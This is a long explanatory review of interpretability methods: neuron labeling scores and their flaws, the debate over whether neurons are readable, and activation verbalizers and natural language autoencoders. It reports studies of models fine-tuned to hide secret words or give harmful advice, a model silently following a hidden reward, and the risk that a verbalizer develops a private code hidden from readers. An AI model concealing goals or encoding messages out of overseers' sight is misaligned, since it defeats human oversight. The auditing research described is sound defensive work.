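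This is a fairly harsh test, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had only claimed that its best labels accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations. The false positives are harder to excuse. Huang and colleagues explain them with the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". Half of that label is wrong, but its score drops only if a test text contains "2001", and only the five random texts are likely to. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

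Asking people to check the labels doesn't necessarily help. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that most human studies show people only the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly. A label that is much too broad looks accurate on those texts.

Even if a neuron's label is accurate, the model might not use the neuron in the way the label suggests. Huang and colleagues tested this by copying neurons' activations from one prompt into another. For example, "The year after 2000 is" should lead to 2001, and "The year after 2023 is" to 2024. If a set of neurons represents the year, copying their activations from the first prompt into the second should change the second answer to 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, choosing the neurons whose GPT-4 labels most confidently named the concept. On most tasks, these neurons worked about as well as randomly chosen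 ones.

Choosing neurons by how well their activations tracked the relevant words worked much better than choosing them by GPT-4's labels. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. The labels were therefore a poor guide to which neurons to change, at least for these concepts. Huang and colleagues also found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the predicted way.

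OpenAI's researchers knew that their labels left this out. They gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might be preparing the model to capitalize the next word or might be counting sentences. They had also designed a better score, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions while the target model runs:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output when using the predictions) / (change in output when using the neuron's average)

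If using the average shifts the model's output probabilities by 0.10 and using the predictions shifts them by 0.02, the score is 0.8. A label scores higher when it correctly predicts the activations that affect the output. Calculating this score takes a lot of computation, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### Good scores for networks that have learned nothing

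A score should also distinguish a network that has learned something from one that hasn't. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on both and had Llama 3.1 70B label the features. Llama then took a test called fuzzing, in which it saw the label and some texts with a few tokens marked, and judged whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

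In many settings, especially for the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. But a network can still fail the test, because scores dropped to near chance in a control where Heap and colleagues replaced every input token with fresh random noise, so that the same word looked different each time it appeared.

The likely reason is that a random network still treats different words differently. Its features mostly fired on one or a few tokens, and a label like "fires on the word *the*" is correct and easily passes the test. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts, but the average score didn't reflect this. Label scores therefore measure whether a label fits a feature, and researchers need a separate test for whether the feature reflects anything the model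 learned.

### Passing the test without reading the label

In autumn 2026, Chen asked in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* how well a simple rule could do on these tests if it ignored both the label and the text.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores thousands of fuzzing runs. In texts where a feature is active, its software marks the tokens with an activation of at least 30% of the maximum. In the other texts, which serve as the wrong examples, it marks a fixed number of tokens, based on how many tokens in the first group are active at all. More tokens are active at all than reach the 30% threshold, so the wrong examples end up with more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9. A rule that is given the fixed number and only counts marks gets 96.9% right, while the language models that read the labels got 83.8%. Chen also tried a rule that infers the pattern from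 the marks in a run. On 500 new features, it got 90.2% right, against 84.4% for the language models.

OpenAI's data files leak information about the activations in a different way, by listing the five texts with the strongest activations first. Predicting 1 for every token in those texts and 0 for everything else gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels.

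Chen's other results suggest that the interpreters had not been cheating. GPT-4 never saw the order of the files. When Chen gave right and wrong examples the same pattern of marks, the counting rule dropped to chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, which had produced some of the stored runs, hardly changed. On fresh passages cut at random points, a commercial scoring model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 using the real labels and 0.013 using shuffled ones. The labels evidently help to predict activations. But a figure like 84% is hard to interpret on its own, so Chen recommends always publishing the score of the best label-free rule next to it. The study did not show that published rankings of features or methods are wrong.

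### Are neurons readable after all?

Nick Cammarata came up with the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons. In October 2026, by then at the startup Goodfire, he argued in a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that he and much of the field had misread the evidence for superposition and that neurons are mostly readable as they are.

The argument starts with InceptionV1, the image model behind much of that evidence. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, adding architectural improvements that later researchers had introduced for other reasons, and reports that 99% to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network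 had several for particular kinds. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, the small versions should have mixed such concepts the most.

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and gradually extends to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic. The difference matters for labeling because superposition would make the neuron's patterns an arbitrary mix, but if Cammarata is right, a good label can follow how each pattern led to the next.

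For language models, Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Modern neurons can take large positive or negative values, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand 2% to 4%. By his most generous measure, the 2023 project had found 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata acknowledges that the new estimates are uncertain, because they depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one function. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The 90% is best treated as an informed judgement, since someone stricter about what counts as related would get a lower percentage from the same neurons.

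The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is easier to evaluate. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The paper reports three main results.

Most of the experts' activations have little effect on the model's predictions. Setting the weakest 92.2% of them to zero on each run raised the model's loss (its error in predicting text) by only 2.9%. An interpreter that explains only the strong activations may therefore explain most of what the neurons do.

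They also found that most neurons have a single role or one that dominates. They defined roles by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, so two uses of a neuron can count as one role even if the texts that activate it look unrelated. They agree that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which another model then used to make predictions. That model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a label that is too broad can do well. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the label "US states" would still separate most of its passages from random text. A more impressive result came from a test similar to OpenAI's ablation score, in which they switched a neuron off and then put back activations that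 a model had predicted from the description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many features of transcoders, which are networks that imitate an MLP using sparse features, were copies of single neurons, though transcoders also represented many interpretable concepts that the neurons did not. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic examined both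 what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's state. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), however, the neurons of an ordinary network weren't easy to label. GPT-4o-mini labelled 100 random neurons, then used each label to predict which of 20 texts activated the neuron. It got 86.6% right for a network designed to have few active neurons, 43% better than for an ordinary network with the same loss. That puts the ordinary network at about 61%, when guessing gives 50%. But GPT-4o-mini is a weak interpreter by current standards, and it wrote its labels from only the texts that activated each neuron most strongly, so better tools might close much of the gap.

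The most detailed reply to Goodfire concerns the claim that few activations matter. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss may rise by at most 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The group also noticed that Tigges and colleagues had left an expert that processes every token out of their calculation. With that expert included, their model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. The correction weakens Goodfire's first result but doesn't overturn it, because most activations are still unnecessary. The group's figures mainly show that explaining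 one prediction gets harder as models grow, even if every neuron has a good label.

Several well-known researchers were unimpressed by the essay, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford, who worked with Huang on the 2023 tests, thought it was little more than a hunch that made the hard problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

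Potts's complaint applies better to the essay, which was presented as a working hypothesis, than to the paper with measurements that followed three weeks later. Nanda's fits his team's position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving concrete safety problems. By that standard, readable neurons matter only if they help with such problems. As for Hilton's figure, there is no agreed way to measure how much of a network people understand. But his view and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because someone can know what nearly every neuron responds to and still understand very little of how the network reaches an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and says some readers have taken his claims too far.

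Another objection concerns the texts on which Goodfire tested its descriptions. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wants them tested on gibberish, on patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and on malicious prompts designed to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI gave a similar warning about its own labels in 2023, because a label that only describes a correlation in ordinary text may fail on unusual text.

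Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It markets products based on interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive is particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a good reason to give the measurements more weight than the 90% estimate, and to give other groups' findings more weight than either.

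### From labels to a computation

Even if every neuron had a perfect label, it might not be clear how the network computes its answers. In the small network from the discussion of competing explanations, hidden unit u fires when at least one of two inputs is 1, and hidden unit v fires when both are. Those labels are exactly right and would score 1, but they don't show how the output unit combines u and v. It fires when u − v is greater than 0.5, but it could combine the same two units differently.

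| Inputs | u | v | Fires if u − v > 0.5 | Fires if u + v > 0.5 | Fires if u + v > 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No | No |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both 1 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |

The three versions detect "exactly one", "at least one" and "both". The labels for u and v don't distinguish the three versions, which differ in how the output unit weighs the two signals. A label for the output unit would distinguish them, but only by restating what the network does, which anyone could find out by trying the four possible inputs.

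Language models have the same problem on a much larger scale. With 286,000 neurons involved in processing a single token, about 41 billion pairs might interact, and labels don't show which ones do. Adolfi and colleagues' hardness results suggest that no fast method will find the interacting pairs in every network.

Most labels also describe only what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" in answers to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated label based on the neuron's activations doesn't mention John, so someone who knew only that label could not have predicted what the neuron contributes to either answer. A second label for the neuron's output would help in this case, but facts in these models usually depend on many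 neurons at once. Shone and Dunlap generally had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons did represent something related to the fact.

Researchers have begun to combine labels with tracing. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Arora and colleagues find the neurons behind a particular answer using gradients, which measure how much a small change in one neuron would affect the output. For subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "is" or "are", they report circuits about as small and faithful as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Labels then make the circuit readable, but the evidence that it produces the answer comes from the tracing and the interventions.

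Labels can be useful for some purposes even if they don't explain what the rest of the network does with a neuron's signal. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For this task, a neuron only needs to fire reliably on harmful text.

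## Translating internal states into sentences

A label summarizes what one neuron responds to across many texts. But someone investigating a particular answer usually wants an account of everything the model represents at one point in one text. That information is in the activation, and researchers now turn activations into sentences using language models, which are called verbalizers when used this way.

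### Putting an activation into a prompt

The early verbalizers needed no training. A language model can summarize a passage in its prompt, so in early 2024 two groups replaced the passage with an activation and asked the model to describe it.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general method. It runs the target model on a text and copies the activation at one token and layer. It then runs a model on a second prompt, such as "The largest city in x", where x is a placeholder, and replaces the activation at x with the copy. The model then writes an answer without access to the original text.

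They applied this to the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, with a second prompt designed to elicit a description of whatever was in the placeholder. The descriptions changed from layer to layer.

| Layer | Description (abridged) |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | A title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
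| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles |

The token at this position is just "Wales", so the model seems to take in the preceding words gradually over the first six layers. A probe could not have shown this as easily, because it can only choose among labels fixed in advance.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared the method with probes on 12 tasks, such as naming a company's chief executive from the activation for the company. The method was clearly more accurate on six tasks and clearly less accurate on one. For chief executives, it got 48% right, against 5% for the probe. The test setup somewhat favoured the method, because an answer counted as correct if inserting the activation at any layer produced it, and half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing the probe.

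A correct answer doesn't show that the activation contained that answer. If an activation encodes only the United States, the layers after the insertion can still retrieve New York. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of those layers.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, tried to separate what comes from the activation from what the model adds. Their example is an activation that yields "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". It might contain all of this, or it might contain only "Mount Everest", with the model completing the sentence from habit. They score each word by how much the activation raises its probability:

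relevance = P(word | earlier words, activation inserted) − P(word | earlier words, no activation)

Suppose removing the activation lowers the probability of "Everest" from 0.90 to 0.01, but lowers the probability of "attraction" only from 0.80 to 0.78. The scores are the drops, 0.89 and 0.02, so "Everest" depends on the activation far more than "attraction" does. A word with a high score can still be wrong, so a separate test measured accuracy, using short descriptions of events in a text adventure game. The model had to choose which of two states an object was in at the end, based on the object's activation. It chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, about as often as a probe trained on 100 examples.

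### Training on questions with known answers

An ordinary language model never receives activations from its middle layers as input in place of words, so there is little reason to expect it to interpret them well. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a model to interpret them. This training requires activations whose content is already known, so they instructed another model to adopt a persona, for example to talk like a pirate, and collected its activations during a conversation, in some cases only from messages that came after the instruction. They then trained the interpreting model to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations, using the instruction to determine the right answers.

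In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about ordinary texts, such as whether a review is positive. They also had the model predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received, which needs no labels and works with any text. To insert an activation v, they add it to the activation h already at the placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

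h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Their most interesting tests concern facts that never appear in the text. In one, the target models had learned a guessing game in which they hint at a secret word but never state it. The oracle had trained only on the original model's activations, yet it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. In another, the researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies and then gave them only a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva". The oracles for open models correctly identified the person's favourite food and similar facts about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

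These scores are low, but they are evidence that an oracle can read facts that can't be determined from the transcript. Simpler methods can also recover some of these facts. On one of three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than the best of the methods that use only prompts, such as getting the model to complete "The secret is...".

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess, because nothing in the training teaches them to express uncertainty. The answers can also depend on how the question is worded, and someone has to think of the question first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles at Anthropic and found that simple rewordings could change the scores by about 10%. They also point out that a question such as whether the model believes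 the user is Russian already suggests an answer, which an oracle can give without reading anything from the activation.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

The main method in the same paper, published in May 2026, is the natural language autoencoder, which needs neither questions nor known answers. Its two models both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and outputs ĥ, its estimate of the original activation. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average squared error, and the target itself stays fixed:

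L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbalizer receives a prompt for a description, with the activation in place of one token. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that h came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear transformation converts its final activation into ĥ.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, because the right answer, h, is available. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning, because its output is a series of discrete word choices. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller errors more likely.

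Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose there are only four activations, all equally common: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 1 from it. If the reconstructor turns the description of (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. If it does equally well on the other three, the FVE is 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.6. Perfect copies would score 1, and a reconstructor that always output the average would score 0.

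Training this pair from scratch doesn't work well, because the verbalizer starts by writing nonsense. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start, for which they cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a passage on Korean history cut off in the middle of "Joseon", Claude mentioned the formal style of a chronicle, the expected account of a cabinet meeting, and the need to finish the dynasty's name. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activations from the summaries.

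The warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.6. Each doubling of training steps adds roughly the same amount, so equal gains take more and more steps. For Google's open Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Throughout this stage, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from the style it learned in the warm start.

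### Do the descriptions become more informative?

A better FVE is of little use unless people also learn more from the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this on five tasks where they knew what an activation should contain, and scores rose during training for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% in classifying the original text from the descriptions for Opus 4.6, perhaps because the warm start had already taught the verbalizer to summarize texts. These results show that training helps, but not that anyone needs the method for such questions, since a language model that read the original text would probably do very well on all five tasks.

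The FVE is also a poor guide for comparing target models. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout but did best on four of the five tasks.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used a more demanding test on three open models. A description of "Alice lent Bob a book" should help a reader answer who lent the book, and a description of "Bob lent Alice a book" should point to the other answer. They compared the probability a judge model gave to the correct answer when it had the right description with the probability it gave when it had a description of a closely related text. The typical ratio between the two was about 1.8 to 3 after the warm start, and rose to about 3.3 to 11 within a few hundred steps of further training. This is good evidence that the descriptions come to include details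 of the particular text and not just its topic, although unsupported claims also became more numerous.

The two models might also develop a private code. The verbalizer could, for instance, use the order of its bullet points to convey something that the words don't, which would raise the FVE without helping a human reader. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the descriptions paraphrased, shuffled or translated into French before the reconstructor read them. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. It fell much more when they shortened the descriptions to two or three sentences or removed contradictions, but those changes delete content, so some loss was inevitable.

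These tests make it unlikely that the descriptions contain a code based on exact wording or order. They would miss a code based on meaning, such as the consistent relabelling in Denamganaï's argument, because a French translation would preserve it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the score of the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer to that of an independent one. This comparison is a better check for a code based on meaning, provided the independent reconstructor didn't learn from the same descriptions.

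### Changing an answer by editing a description

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and test how the change affects the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the opening of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the next line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model plans the rhyme before it starts the second line.

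They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor then turned both versions into activations, and the researchers took the difference:

Δ = (activation rebuilt from the edited text) − (activation rebuilt from the original text)

Finally, they added Δ, scaled to a chosen strength, to the target's real activation at that one token. At high enough strengths, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The method worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

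The edited text contained the word "mouse", so Δ might simply have made the model more likely to write about mice, whatever it had been planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation within the prompt and added the resulting difference to the model's activation. The model gave odd numbers more often than it had before the edit, and more often than when they added a random vector of the same kind. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the model must have used the information about the penalty to choose its answer.

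Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about what would be rewarded. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker reading, in which adding Δ may work like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalized. In that case, the experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but the activation could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than a belief.

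The weaker reading also seems right because Δ comes entirely from the reconstructor. The experiments therefore test whether the reconstructor can translate "mouse" or "penalty" into something the target can use, which it might do even if the original description was wrong about the activation. Replacing the target's whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description is a harder test, because the translation must also preserve everything else the model needs. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the couplet, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. Haiku 3.5 consistently changed its rhyme when the autoencoder read the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

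The reward experiment is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt strongly affected how often Opus 4.6 chose even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

### Why a false description can score well

The loss compares two lists of numbers, and no term in it depends on whether the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the objective doesn't require the text to be readable either. The descriptions are in ordinary English because of the warm start and the penalty for departing from its style.

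Šekrst and Geld explain the problem by distinguishing between identifying an activation and characterizing what it does. For example, a description might state that the model is likely to use words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words to find the right region of activation space. If the verbalizer replaced the second claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording moved the reconstructed activation. A false claim would improve the score if it moved the reconstructed activation closer to the original.

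True statements about a text's topic probably help to identify the activation, which would explain why training made the descriptions more informative. Training puts much less pressure on statements about what the model is thinking or trying to do to be true. The warm start gives some reason for concern because its prompt told Claude to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of the text, although Claude saw only the text and not the activation. The verbalizer therefore learned to write about a model's thinking from examples that Claude had imagined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases.

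Chalnev independently developed a very similar method. Denamganaï reports that the method's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes were better at classifying the same activations, though. Chalnev concluded that the 95.7% figure mostly confirmed that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

The objective can also fail to reward a true statement. In the example with four activations, "the second number is zero" narrows the possibilities to (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 in one case and 4 in the other, an average of 2. Without any description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. No other guess of length 1 does better, and the reconstructor's output always has length 1 in the released versions. Lek and colleagues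 prove more generally that extra information doesn't improve the best possible score if it leaves the average of the remaining candidates unchanged.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. The description can then help by ruling out candidates for the original activation that the noisy copy alone may not distinguish. On three open models, this method kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims. The reward still depends only on how well the description predicts activations, so a false clue can earn reward if it improves the prediction.

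Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, describes activations as encoding Claude's thoughts and the method as turning those thoughts into text. The reconstruction score can't justify a claim that strong. But Anthropic notes that the descriptions can be wrong, and says its researchers read them for recurring themes and try to confirm findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that findings are hardest to confirm where confirmation matters most. Researchers can check a claim about ordinary behaviour with an intervention or by looking through the training data, but they may have no independent way to check a claim about a hidden goal.

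### What an activation contains and how the model computed it

Even if every sentence a verbalizer wrote were true, the sentences would describe only individual states of the model. A mechanistic explanation has to show how one state leads to the next.

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, a verbalizer reading the activation at the "=" might correctly report that the answer is 95. Like a successful probe, that report would not show whether Haiku carries the 1. Reading more layers would help only partly. For example, the descriptions of "Diana, Princess of Wales" show the order in which information becomes available at one position, but not which components put it there.

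The verbalizer might also describe steps that the target never took. Because it is a complete language model, it can solve an addition problem itself and add a remark about carrying, even if the activation only identifies the problem. Such inference worries Fraser-Taliente and colleagues most, because nobody can trace a phrase to the part of the activation that caused it. They say their autoencoders currently give no insight into the algorithms a model implements or how its representations combine across layers. Most of the autoencoders they evaluated read a single layer about two thirds of the way through the target, so these would also miss anything the model represents only at other depths.

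A verbalizer is therefore more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for settling them. It can draw attention to something nobody had thought to ask about, as happened in some of Anthropic's pre-release audits. Interventions can then show whether the model uses that information.

### Describing what fine-tuning changed

Auditors often want to know how a model differs from an earlier version, because many unwanted behaviours come from fine-tuning. They could run both versions on the same prompt, subtract one activation from the other and give the difference to a verbalizer. This might not work, because natural language autoencoders train only on whole activations.

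Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this in October 2026 with the autoencoders that Anthropic had released for four open models. They started with arithmetic on single words, using analogies like "man is to king as woman is to queen". If differences between activations have consistent meanings, then

h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)

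should lead to a description that mentions a queen. Over about 30,000 combinations, the descriptions named the target word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the word that had been subtracted. The verbalizer might have got there by naming one of the added words and drifting to a related one. But when a description mentioned neither of the added words, it named the target even more often, 91% to 95% of the time. The verbalizers evidently respond to the direction of a combined activation and not only to the words that went into it.

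They also checked whether an autoencoder still works on a fine-tuned version of its target model. After light fine-tuning, reconstruction was roughly as good as before in three of the four models and clearly worse in the largest, Llama-3.3-70B. The original autoencoder was unusable on a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extensive further training on code.

The next test used models fine-tuned for the same secret-word game that Karvonen and colleagues had used. For each model, the verbalizer received the difference between that model's activations and the original model's on prompts unrelated to the secret. The secret word appeared in the descriptions for most of the models. The signal was strongest at tokens that come before the user's message, where the activations are the same whatever the user asks, so an auditor could find the word without making the model write anything. A few of the successes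 mean little, because the descriptions often mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", even for models with other secrets.

The method was less successful with models fine-tuned to give harmful advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports. An AI agent read the descriptions and wrote a hypothesis about what the fine-tuning had done, and a grader scored the hypothesis from 1 to 5. Hypotheses averaged 2.7 with the autoencoder, 3.2 with an activation oracle, and 3.6 with a method designed for comparing models. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.8. One reason seems to be that the descriptions usually start with the genre and format of a text. The financial advice came up only in passing, and the agent took the genre to be the main finding.

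Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained two of the verbalizers further on differences, with a bonus for each description that named the right word. They trained on six secret words and many analogies, and tested on seven other secret words. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Other models' secret words mostly appeared in less than 2% of descriptions, so the verbalizer had not just learned to list likely secrets. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. Unlike the reconstruction score, the bonus directly rewards a correct statement about the model, but it requires training examples whose secret the researchers already know.

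## Controlled tests of whether the translation describes the target model

When a verbalizer receives an activation from a sentence about the United States and mentions the dollar, it may have decoded the currency from the activation. It may also have decoded only the country and added the currency itself. Recent experiments can distinguish between these possibilities.

### What the text alone can answer

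In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) started with a standard test that includes questions like the one about the dollar. Other questions ask which sport an athlete plays, which company makes a product, or which constellation contains a star. They evaluated Patchscopes on a single activation and a LatentQA verbalizer on the activations of every token. In their main comparison, the verbalizer was a copy of the target. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared within the first 20 tokens.

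For comparison, they gave the same model the original text and the question, without any activations. The average scores were as follows.

| What the answering model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Activations of all tokens (LatentQA) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One activation (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |

This means the test couldn't show whether the verbalizers learned anything from the activations beyond what was in the text. A high score shows that information about the input survives in the activations, but anyone with the prompt already has that information.

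Li and colleagues then tested whether a verbalizer could, in effect, be reading the prompt. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to recover text from activations. Given the activations of all tokens, it recovered the text almost perfectly, reproducing "released in the United States on May 2, 2003" word for word. Given only the last token's activation, it recovered the gist, a release in the United States, but gave the wrong date, September 23, 2003.

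Li and colleagues had Llama answer the test questions from the recovered text. The ordinary model again averaged 0.64 with text recovered from all the activations, but a version fine-tuned on LatentQA's training data averaged only 0.54. The best average with text recovered from one activation was about 0.3, somewhat below Patchscopes. However, Patchscopes had an advantage, because they inserted each activation into all 32 layers and counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer.

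These experiments show that a verbalizer could do well just by recovering the text, but they don't show that verbalizers actually do this. Finding out requires questions that the text can't answer.

### A person only the target has read about

Li and colleagues invented 72 people, including Thexyx Wyryx, who lives in the country of Lumina, plays a sport called Prismcourt, and likes a dish called Braiseroast. They had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, then fine-tuned a target model on these texts. Before this training, the target model could not complete any sentences about these people correctly. Afterwards, its accuracy ranged from 50% for favourite board games to 92% for favourite kinds of music.

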